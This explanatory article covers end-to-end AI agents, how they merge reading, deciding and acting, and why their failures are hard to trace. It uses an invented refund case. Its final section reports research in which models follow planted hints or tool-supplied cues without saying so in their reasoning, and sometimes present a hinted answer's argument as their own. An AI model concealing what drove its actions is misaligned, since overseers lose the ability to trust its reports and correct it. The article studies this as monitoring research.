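# End-to-end AI agents and the difficulty of diagnosing their failures

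## What is an end-to-end agent, and what happens in its loop?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by repeatedly taking in information about its situation and acting on it. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage, whether with an answer, computer code or a request to another program. In an end-to-end agent, one model handles everything from observation to action, with no separate stage in between whose output a person could inspect. Businesses use such agents to write software and deal with customers. When an agent fails, the wrong action is usually easy to see, such as deleting a file or paying the wrong person. The cause is harder to find because different faults can lead to the same action, and each needs a different fix.

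Any agent repeats four steps in a loop. It observes (takes in a message, a file or a camera image), interprets (works out what the observation means for the task), decides what to do, and acts. The result of the action is the next thing it observes. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes the loop in nearly these terms and adds that most current agents make each pass with a single call to a language model. Interpreting and deciding therefore both happen inside that call.

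### A refund that should not have gone out

In an invented example, an online shop sells a pair of headphones for $180, delivered by courier on 3 March. On 14 April, 42 days later, the buyer writes to the shop's customer-service agent to ask for a refund. The shop grants refunds within 30 days of delivery, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it looks up the purchase and requests a refund, a clerk in the payments office approves it, and the buyer gets $180. The agent went through its loop three times.

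| Pass | Observe | Interpret | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's message, with an order number | What does the buyer want? | Find the purchase | Call the order lookup |
| 2 | The purchase record | Is the order still inside the 30 days? | Pay or refuse | Call the refund tool for $180 |
| 3 | A notice that the clerk has approved and the payment has gone out | Is anything left to do? | Close the case | Tell the buyer that the money is on its way |

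Only the columns for observing and acting describe events someone could have watched. The entries under "Interpret" and "Decide" are questions and choices that a human employee would have faced at that point. The model produced the refund request in one go, and nobody knows whether it considered the 30 days.

Commercial systems already work much like this. According to Amazon's notice *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (AWS, 2025), agents on its customer-service platform can look up an order and process a refund with no human involved. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a newer version whose agents verify the order and issue the refund. They pass the case to a person only if the sum exceeds a preset company limit or the case needs human judgment. The invented shop is more cautious, since its clerk has to approve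 every refund.

### The parts of the agent

The model is the trained program at the centre of the agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a function from a context $c$ to an output $y$, or $y = LM_m(c)$, where $m$ identifies the model. On the second pass of the refund case, $c$ is everything the model is given. The model cannot move money itself and only produces $y$, a line of text that names the refund tool and gives the order number and the amount.

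The prompt is that context, the instructions and information that reach the model as text. In the shop, it holds the refund rules, descriptions of the available tools, the buyer's message and, from the second pass on, the purchase record. It should also hold today's date, because a language model has no clock and needs the date to work out how long ago the item was delivered. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, opens the airline agent's instructions with the current date and time.

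A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call. The shop's agent has two tools, an order lookup that only reads data and a refund tool that changes the shop's accounts. *PolicyGuide* (2026) also distinguishes read-only tools from "mutating" ones. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, the tools are ordinary Python functions, and the same call on the same database always has the same effect. Language models are less consistent. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next even though nobody has changed anything.

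The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and determines when to stop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies the design to robots, describes a loop in which the harness gathers the context, the model reads it and picks an action, and the harness runs the tool call and appends the result for the next pass. A reply with no tool call ends the task, which is why the refund case stops after the closing message to the buyer.

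De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, adds the condition that the software must include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. In the shop, this control is the pause that holds every refund until the clerk approves it. De Macedo also warns that "harness" can mean test software that runs a model through a set of tasks and grades it from outside.

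The reviewer is a person who approves, corrects or supervises the agent's actions. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to settle in advance which of an agent's decisions a human must review before they take effect, which a human can review afterwards, and which need no review.

### Two meanings of "policy"

The shop's 30-day rule is a written policy, a rule that the operator wants the agent to follow. Researchers who train agents use "policy" differently, to mean the mapping from what the agent has seen to its next action. In a trained agent, this mapping is the learned policy. The usage is older than today's language models. *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017) describes a component named the "policy learner", which takes an estimate of where the conversation stands and chooses the next move.

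When the shop shortens its limit from 30 days to 14, someone edits one line of the rules. This changes the written policy but not the learned policy, which stays the same until someone retrains the model. The harness now feeds the new text into the same learned policy, which may or may not produce a different action. The written policy can affect the agent's behaviour only through this text, unless a programmer also builds it into a tool or the harness.

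Yao and colleagues tested how much an agent's compliance with a written policy depends on having the policy. They deleted it from the prompt of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and counted how many tasks the agent still completed. In the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, success fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. In the airline, which has intricate rules about baggage and fare classes, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of the shop agent's correct behaviour did not need the written rules, so an agent can comply with a written policy for months without using it. GPT-4o is old now, but the distinction between complying with a policy and using it does not depend on how good the model is.

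### Step, trajectory and trace

A step is one pass through the loop, from an observation to the action that follows it. Each row of the table is a step. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, write it as

$$\sigma = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_t, s_t),$$

where each $a$ is an action and each $s$ is the state of the system between actions. The refund run has $t = 3$, and the request for $180 is $a_2$.

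The trace is the stored record of a trajectory. Huo and colleagues use "trajectory" for the record too, but the record and the run can differ. Suppose the shop's logging software keeps the tool calls and discards the prompts. The trace will then contain the request for $180 but not the refund rules that were in the model's prompt.

### From separate modules to a single model

Before language models took over this work, engineers mostly built customer-service systems as a chain of modules. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) lists the four usual modules. Language understanding turns the customer's sentence into a structured form, state tracking records what the conversation has established, the dialogue policy chooses the next action, and language generation puts that action into words. Engineers often trained the understanding, tracking and generation modules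 separately and combined them later.

In such a system, the understanding module would output something like "request: refund", the tracker would add "days since delivery: 42", and the dialogue policy would answer "refuse". If the system wrongly issued a refund, an engineer could read these outputs in order and find where 42 had become 24, or where "refuse" had become "pay". *A Modular Task-oriented Dialogue System Using a Neural Mixture-of-Experts* (2019) counts this as a benefit of explicit modules, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes the same benefit in modular driving software.

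Errors in the pipeline's earlier modules carried through to the later ones, which had no way to send a correction back, as *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (2021) explains. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) also lists credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a system is responsible for an outcome, among the pipeline's main limitations. Reading what the modules passed to one another helped an engineer who already suspected a particular module, but it did not show which of the four had caused a customer's complaint.

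The end-to-end design removes the hand-offs. The model takes in the buyer's message and the purchase record and produces a refund request, and the number 42 may not appear at any point in between.

### "End-to-end" and "opaque"

"End-to-end" describes how the parts of a system connect, and "opaque" describes what an outsider can see of it, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

The term "end-to-end" comes from machine learning. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as applying gradient-based learning to a system as a whole. Gradient-based learning improves a system through many small numerical adjustments. The shop's agent is end-to-end only in a looser sense, because this training doesn't include the refund tool or the clerk. As in the strict sense, though, one trained model handles the stages that engineers used to build separately.

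Whether a system is end-to-end doesn't determine whether anyone can read its intermediate steps. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* reports that some end-to-end dialogue systems keep the old modules and tune them all in a single training procedure. *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (2023) calls these "modularly end-to-end", to distinguish them from "fully end-to-end" systems. A modularly end-to-end system can still output a readable intermediate result, such as a count of days. A modular system can also be opaque, but opacity depends on who is looking, whereas being end-to-end does not. If a shop rents a chain of four modules from a supplier and receives only the final replies, the system is opaque to the shop but not to the supplier's engineers, who can read every hand-off.

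### Five suspects

On 15 April the shop's manager finds the payment and wants to know what went wrong. The fault could lie in the model, the written policy, the prompt, the tools or the reviewer.

The model may have had everything it needed and still got the answer wrong. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026), a study of agents in manufacturing, points out that an agent can fail while every tool is correct, for example by attaching a value to the wrong item or misapplying a rule. The shop's model may have misread 3 March as a later date, or it may have recognised that the buyer was 12 days late and requested the refund anyway. Li and colleagues treat misreading and bad choice as separate faults, but the action alone does not show which one occurred. Measurements from inside the system may not show this either. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) describes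 an observer who has data on both perception and tool use but struggles to tell which failed, because the two sets of data use incompatible metrics.

Perhaps the model read the written policy faithfully and the policy was badly drafted. Suppose the policy allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery" but elsewhere gives the waiting time for a refund in business days, as the policy in Yao and colleagues' benchmark does. If the 30 days are also business days, the buyer wrote in on the last permitted day and the refund was in order, because six weeks contain exactly 30 business days when there is no public holiday. The manager meant calendar days but never wrote that down. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reports that small ambiguities in a benchmark's policy rules can change whether a run counts as a success.

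Even if the rules on file are clear, the harness may have inserted last year's version into the prompt, with a limit of 60 days, or left out today's date. A fault like this can appear suddenly in an agent that has worked well for months. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that an update to the harness can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

The tools give the manager two things to check. If an employee corrected the buyer's address on 20 March, and the order lookup returned the date of that edit as the date of delivery, then the model saw an order only 25 days old. The refund tool, for its part, paid out on a 42-day-old order without any check of its own. Yao and colleagues gave their airline the same weakness on purpose. Its customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours, with tighter conditions after that, and the written policy warns the agent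 that "the API does not check these". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

That leaves the clerk, who could have stopped the payment and did not. The approval screen may have shown a name and an amount but no dates. Or it may have shown all the dates, and the clerk either clicked without reading them or read them and decided to be generous.

In every version, the shop's accounts show the same entry, a $180 refund paid on 14 April for headphones delivered on 3 March. More than one version can be true at once. If the model miscounted, the refund tool checked nothing and the clerk did not look, then any one of the three could have prevented the payment by working properly. Each failure is therefore a correct answer when the manager asks what caused the refund.

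## How do today's agents merge reading, deciding and acting?

After reading the purchase record and before requesting the refund, the shop's agent had to decide whether the order was still within the 30 days and what to do about it. Current agents make such decisions in different ways. Some write out their reasoning before each tool call, some learn the whole process from reading the screen to clicking the mouse by trial and error, and some pick from a list of options without writing anything. In each design, one trained model both reads and decides.

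### Reasoning text between tool calls

Most language-model agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting". At time $t$, the agent has a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which holds every observation $o$ and action $a$ so far. It takes its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, and this $\pi$ is the learned policy. Without ReAct, the possible actions are moves in the outside world, such as running a search or clicking a link. ReAct adds any passage of text to the possible actions. Such a passage, a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only joins the context, where the model reads it before producing whatever comes next.

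On the second pass of the refund case, the model might write that the parcel arrived on 3 March, that today is 14 April and that 42 days have gone by. It then writes a refusal or a tool call, usually in the same model call, with that sentence now in its context.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM-540B, without retraining it for the main experiments. They put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several Wikipedia passages, the model gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time with thoughts and 25.7% without. On FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. ReAct beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 points in a simulated web shop.

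The paper also recommended thoughts as an aid to diagnosis, because a person can read them to see what a decision rested on. It used this method to sort a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand, and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. Another 29% were correct answers worded differently from the answer key.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the source of the gains. In its experiments, success in tasks like the household game came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, not from alternating thoughts and actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. The models tested had picked up the format from examples in the prompt, so the result may not apply to models that developers have since trained to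 reason.

A ReAct agent writes a thought before it acts, but nothing requires the action to follow from the thought. In the old chain of modules, the dialogue policy received only what the tracker passed on, so a decision made from "days since delivery: 42" had to depend on that 42. A ReAct agent still has the full context when it writes the action, so it can write "42 days" in its thought and request the refund anyway. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) describes interpretation, estimation, action selection and output generation as "entangled inside a single model call" in many current systems.

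### Agents trained from screenshot to click

Some agents operate ordinary software through its screen, as a person does. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents one from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The agent receives a screenshot, writes a short thought and outputs a mouse or keyboard action, such as a click at exact screen coordinates. The computer carries out the action, and a new screenshot starts the next step. The same network plans to press a "Refund" button and finds it on the screen, whereas a modular system might use a separate model for each task.

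ByteDance's researchers took an existing model that reads images and text and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Part of this training taught it to describe screens and answer questions about them, and part used recorded sequences of actions with reasoning text added. The researchers then let the model attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual machines, filtered the records of those attempts, and trained it on the good ones. Annotators also marked mistakes and supplied the action the model should have taken. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to choose the better action than the worse one.

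UI-TARS therefore learned mostly from examples and corrections. Its successor UI-TARS-2, whose technical report *VLAA-GUI* (2026) cites, moved to reinforcement learning over many turns. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The reward can depend only on the final outcome. For example, a program can check whether a file is in the right folder or a booking exists, and score the attempt 1 or 0. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), OpenAI trained its Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, partly this way, on tasks whose outcomes a program could verify.

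*ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source agent that operates phone apps with taps, swipes and keystrokes. It practises on many virtual phones in parallel or on real ones. Rewards for the outcome require no human labelling, and a second model adds a score for each step. The trained agent is small by current standards, with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It completes 17.1% of the tasks on the MobileWorld benchmark, 6.0 percentage points more than an earlier agent of the same size.

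### Decision models

Given a list of options, a decision model returns a probability for each in a single pass, without writing text. Companies also sell such models as "System One" models, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking. *GLiDE* (2026) gives an example close to the shop's case. A parcel has arrived damaged, and the question is what the agent should do next. The desired output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for passing the case on and 0.04 for asking for more information.

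One way to get such numbers is to adapt a language model. The developer puts the case, the question and the options into one prompt and labels each option with a letter. The prompt ends at the point where the letter of the answer would come next. An ordinary language model would now pick a token and carry on writing. The decision model stops there, and the software reads off the raw score, or logit, that the network gives each letter. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes the conversion of these scores into probabilities. For $K$ options with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$,

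$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ raises or lowers the model's overall confidence. Developers set it on test cases so that, ideally, options given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Suppose that in the refund case the logits are 2 for "refund", 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "ask a colleague". At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 2$ they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The model's confidence in "refund", the wrong option, is lower, but that option still ranks first because changing $T$ never changes the order.

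Other decision models replace the letters with an output layer trained for the purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reserves the term for models with such a layer, and excludes fast language models that just write very short answers. *SO-Arena* (2026) uses a broader definition that also accepts probabilities read from a language model's logits.

TypeSafe AI, a start-up, launched the first commercial example, Jev, on 14 September 2026. The company's founder, Almeida (2026), reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* and writes that Jev cannot hallucinate. That is true in the narrow sense that Jev can return only the kinds of value the developer asked for, but it can still give the highest probability to the wrong option. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. Hume (2026), in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, tried to infer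 it from 10,000 calls to the service, and describes a system that takes probabilities directly from the internal representations of a pretrained language model.

Rivals followed within weeks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open-source decision models on 1 October, and OpenAI opened its Decisions service to all developers on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) lists choosing an agent's next action as one use, and describes the service as up to ten times as fast as the same underlying model writing text. Willison (2026) notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that Jev and Decisions accept the same three types of question: whether a statement is true, which option to choose, and where something falls on a scale.

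To turn such a model into an agent, a programmer writes a loop that lists the available actions, asks the model to score them and carries out the one with the highest score. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, describes Jev playing the video game Doom this way. Software turns the state of the game into text and asks Jev what the current goal should be, which key to press and whether to hold the trigger. *System 1 agents* (2026) builds complete tool calls from such questions, with a separate question for each value the tool needs. In the shop, the agent would ask which tool to use, then which order and what amount. A log of the answers would show where a wrong order number came from, but not why the agent chose the refund tool, because that one answer covers both the deadline and what to do about it.

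Jev answers every question in isolation, according to TypeSafe AI's developer documentation, *Introduction*, so asking about the deadline and the payment in the same request doesn't connect the two answers. The model could put the chance that the order is too old at 97% and still choose to pay. TypeSafe AI advises developers to split complicated judgments into separate questions and combine the answers in code.

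A decision model's probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed options, so they can't show that the right action is missing. If a mistake in the harness leaves "refuse" off the list and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "refund" at $T = 1$ rises from 0.67 to 0.88, and the agent looks more confident.

Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, calls Jev's design a step back towards black boxes. A decision model gives no explanation for its output, while a language model is also opaque but can offer an explanation, which may be wrong. If Jev marks a message as spam, the developer gets a number and no indication of which words led to it. Willison recommends structured experiments instead, which are cheap because the model is cheap to run.

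### One success rate, many possible agents

The same piece of probability theory describes all of these agents. Let $z$ stand for an interpretation, such as "this order is past the deadline". The learned policy is then a sum over every interpretation the agent might have formed:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid c)\; p(a \mid z, c).$$

The first factor, $p(z \mid c)$, is the probability of reading the context as $z$. The second, $p(a \mid z, c)$, is the probability of taking action $a$ after reading it that way. An observer can estimate the left-hand side from which actions follow which contexts, but cannot directly observe the two factors on the right. The formula is only an analyst's description, and the network need not store $z$ anywhere.

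In an invented example, two shops each receive 1,000 late refund requests, all of which their agents should refuse. Agent A reads the dates correctly 90% of the time and, when it does, decides correctly 90% of the time. Agent B reads them correctly about 82% of the time and, when it does, decides correctly 99% of the time. Every misreading leads to a wrong payment.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
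| Misreads the dates and pays | 100 | 182 |
| Reads the dates correctly and pays anyway | 90 | 8 |
| Refuses, as it should | 810 | 810 |

Both agents succeed 81% of the time, because 0.90 × 0.90 and 0.818 × 0.99 both come to 0.81. More requests of the same kind would make each shop surer of the 81% but would not separate reading errors from decision errors, because the only equation, reading rate × decision rate = 0.81, has two unknowns.

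The two repairs affect the agents differently. If the shops reformat the order record so that no agent could misread it, agent B's success rate rises to 99% and agent A's only to 90%. If they instead fix every bad decision, agent A again reaches 90%, while agent B gains less than one percentage point. A manager who knows only the success rate can't tell which repair is worth paying for.

For simplicity, the example assumes that every misreading ends in a wrong payment, but real agents can be right by luck. Suppose a third agent reads correctly 70% of the time and then decides correctly 90% of the time, but also happens to refuse correctly in 60% of the cases it misreads. Its success rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60, which is again 81%. Telling these agents apart requires measuring something besides the final action, so Li and colleagues ask the model separate factual questions about the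 same case.

### What a reward for the outcome can teach

Training on outcomes runs into the same problem. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in the direction

$$R \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t),$$

averaged over many runs. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the parameters that most increases what follows it, and $R$ is the reward for the whole run. Every action in a run therefore gets the same multiplier. If an agent clicks 50 times and fails because of the twelfth click, the reward contains no sign that the twelfth was the bad one.

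A single step has the same difficulty inside it. Putting the sum over interpretations into the expression for one action gives

$$R\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid c) = R \sum_{z} p(z \mid a, c)\,\bigl[\nabla \log p(z \mid c) + \nabla \log p(a \mid z, c)\bigr].$$

The first term in the square brackets changes how the agent reads, the second changes how it decides, and the same $R$ multiplies both. The weights $p(z \mid a, c)$ are how often the model would have held each interpretation when taking that action, and they do not depend on which interpretation was true. For agent A, the reward favours neither reading nor deciding, because a gain of one percentage point in the accuracy of either raises the success rate by 0.9 of a point.

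Training can even strengthen a mistake. If the agent misreads 3 March as 3 February, it will count 70 days instead of 42 and refuse the refund. Refusing would also be correct at 42 days, so the run earns its reward, which makes the misreading a little more likely next time.

Developers can add other signals, such as the step scores that Tang and colleagues use. These narrow the search for a failure to a particular tap, but each score still covers reading and deciding together. An end-to-end agent can also be trained on one skill separately. Qin and colleagues trained UI-TARS to read screens by having it describe them and answer questions about them. But a model that scores well on these exercises may still have misread the screen on the run that failed.

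### Why builders merge the stages anyway

Any fixed hand-off between modules discards information. Suppose the shop's buyer mentions that the courier left the parcel at a depot and that she could collect it only on 20 March. A module that passes on only "days since delivery: 42" drops the sentence that might justify the refund, and no later module can recover it. A single model can use the whole message when choosing what to do. Qin and colleagues make a similar case for screenshots, arguing that agents that read a text version of the screen, such as a web page's code, depend on formats that are long-winded, differ between platforms and often require special permissions.

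Errors also accumulate along a chain of modules. If four modules each work 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and never cancel out, the chain works 81% of the time. Errors accumulate in a merged model too, as agents A and B show. But training can adjust the whole merged model at once, so the part that decides can learn to allow for the usual mistakes of the part that reads. Qin and colleagues add that modular systems rely on workflows designed by hand by experts, which tend to break on unfamiliar tasks.

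Decision models are also fast and cheap. Li and colleagues measured median times of 206 milliseconds for Jev, 131 for Clef and about 151 for OpenAI Decisions, compared with 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons in text first. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 73 times as much per case as Jev but chose the right action more often.

It is harder to establish whether merging by itself makes agents more capable. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, UI-TARS scored 24.6% with a 50-step limit, compared with 22.0% for Anthropic's Claude. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, it scored 46.6%, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o. Qin and colleagues present these results as evidence that end-to-end models outperform modular frameworks. But Claude's computer-use system also used a single model and worked from screenshots, as *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) points out, so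 the OSWorld result compares two merged agents.

The same paper lists a modular system, CoAct-1, with a much higher score. One model assigns subtasks either to an agent that operates the screen or to one that writes and runs small programs. CoAct-1 reached 60.76% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, while OpenAI's single-model Computer-Using Agent had scored 38.1% on OSWorld at its release. These systems differ in date, underlying model and test version, and CoAct-1 can write programs as well as click. None of the comparisons keeps the model and training data the same and changes only whether the stages are merged.

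Merging also makes training data harder to obtain, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can train a button-finding module on labelled buttons, but an end-to-end agent needs recordings of whole tasks that capture perception, reasoning and action together. People have rarely made such recordings, so UI-TARS had to generate much of its own training data.

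## Does the agent's stated reasoning tell us why it acted?

The obvious way for the shop's manager to find out why the agent paid is to read what it wrote. Suppose the trace shows that, just before requesting the refund, the agent wrote, "The buyer is within the return period, so I will issue the refund." The manager would probably conclude that the model miscounted the days, and might ask a programmer to have the harness do the subtraction. But suppose the purchase record also contained a note from the sales team calling the buyer a valued customer, and the agent would have refused the refund without that note. The agent's sentence would then justify a decision that the note caused, and better arithmetic would not prevent the next wrong payment.

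### Faithfulness, plausibility and monitorability

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines faithfulness in nearly this way for a "chain of thought", the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that people tend to find models' explanations convincing even though it is unclear whether those explanations describe the model accurately. The sentence about the return period is equally plausible whether or not the sales team's note caused the payment.

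Monitorability is a more practical standard. Text is monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect or predict what the model does. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability: whether a reader can understand the text, and whether the text covers the reasoning needed to reach the output. An incomplete account can still be useful. If the agent writes that it will make an exception for a valued customer, a supervisor can stop the payment without knowing what else led to the decision.

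The formula for the learned policy summed over interpretations $z$ that nobody can observe. A similar sum works for the written text $r$, which anyone with the full trace can read:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid c)\; p(a \mid r, c).$$

The text influences the action only if the second factor changes when $r$ changes. Otherwise, the model would have acted the same way whatever it had written. Text that influences the action can still leave out the part of the context $c$ that led the model to write it. Researchers test whether the text influences the action by editing it, and they look for omitted causes by planting hints in the context.

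### The hint experiment

Nobody knows the true process behind a model's answer, so researchers cannot simply compare the text with it. The hint experiment gets around this by adding one cause whose effect they can measure:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record how often it picks a particular wrong option.
2. Ask the same questions with a cue that points to the wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
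3. Count how often the model now picks that option.
4. Among those answers, count how many chains of thought mention the cue.

Suppose a model picks the wrong option on 4 questions out of 100 without the cue and on 40 with it, and 25 of those 40 chains of thought never mention the professor. The model has then followed the cue without mentioning the professor on 25% of the questions. Some of those answers might have been wrong anyway, so *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) subtracts the 4% error rate without the cue, which here leaves 21 percentage points.

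Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated it on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to the summary of their result in *Mind the GAP* (2026), fewer than 20% of the hints that models used appeared in the text. This figure is rough, and newer experiments show that the rate depends heavily on the model and the hint.

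Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The simple version of the hint placed a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. All eleven models followed it more often than chance would explain. After correcting for chance, the rate at which models followed the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was in the middle of the range for leaving them unmentioned, while GPT-5.5 left them unmentioned most often and was only moderately easy to sway. How often cues mislead an agent therefore gives little indication of how openly it writes about them.

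Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues compared four published training stages of one open model, OLMo-3, to find where concealment comes from. After training on worked examples, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about them. It would often derive the right answer, state that it conflicted with the hinted one, and write that it was going with the hint. After developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that argument as its own reasoning. The study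 covers only one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

Which text the trace has kept also matters. Reasoning models write a private chain of thought and then a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The model acknowledged the hint only in the private text in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. If the shop's logging software stores only the agent's visible replies, the manager loses most of the acknowledgements the model wrote.

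*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test confuses unfaithful text with incomplete text. When the researchers sampled more chains of thought for the same question, mentions of a professor's supposed opinion became much more common. They take this as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time but appears in the text only sometimes. The evidence is mixed, because mentions of hints hidden in metadata did not rise in the same way and the automated judge that looked for mentions was inaccurate. The distinction is reasonable, but it is little help to someone looking for a fault, because an accurate but incomplete account still misleads the manager if it leaves out the sales team's note.

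### Cues that arrive through tools

The sales team's note would have reached the agent through the order lookup, not the buyer's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested whether the route makes a difference. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also saw material that revealed the user's leanings, such as a profile or an email chain, with identical wording placed either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

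The researchers counted how often the response sided with the user and, when it did, how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the response. On all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded that decision less often when the material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the user's preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

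Gema and colleagues measured how often a reader would miss the influence altogether by calculating the share of all responses that followed the preference but contained no record of the decision. This share was higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Instructing the models to name their sources did not reliably close the gap between how open they were about tool results and about user messages. The gap shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

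Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call themselves and had each model continue from its result, so they did not observe an agent choosing its own tools over many steps. They also measured opinions rather than payments. Still, most of what a customer-service agent knows about an order comes from tools, and the models were least likely to disclose the influence of that kind of input.

Comparing an agent's reasoning with its actions is also difficult because someone has to decide what conclusion the reasoning reaches. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared two ways of identifying the agent's decision: searching the text for the last matching phrase, and having the agent mark the decision with an explicit tag. The measured rates of mismatch between decision and action differed by a factor of about ten. The study concludes that its agents carried out the decisions they stated,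 but often failed to draw the right decision from their own reasoning.

### Editing the text to see whether the action changes

Lanham and colleagues tested the chains of thought that a large 2023 model had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite all these changes, the model was not relying on its written reasoning.

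The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning, but it still wrote an explanation. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, which suggests that a capable agent may write reasoning it doesn't need for a simple decision, such as one about a refund deadline.

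*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied this kind of test to an agent that acts. The agent had to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Background events sometimes changed a lock without a record of the new state, so the agent had to work it out from the history in its prompt. The small open model Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it didn't write out its reasoning, and in about 2% when it did.

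The researchers then prepared 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the history in its prompt showed that this was wrong. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision changed in at most two pairs, so in this task the reasoning text largely determined the action.

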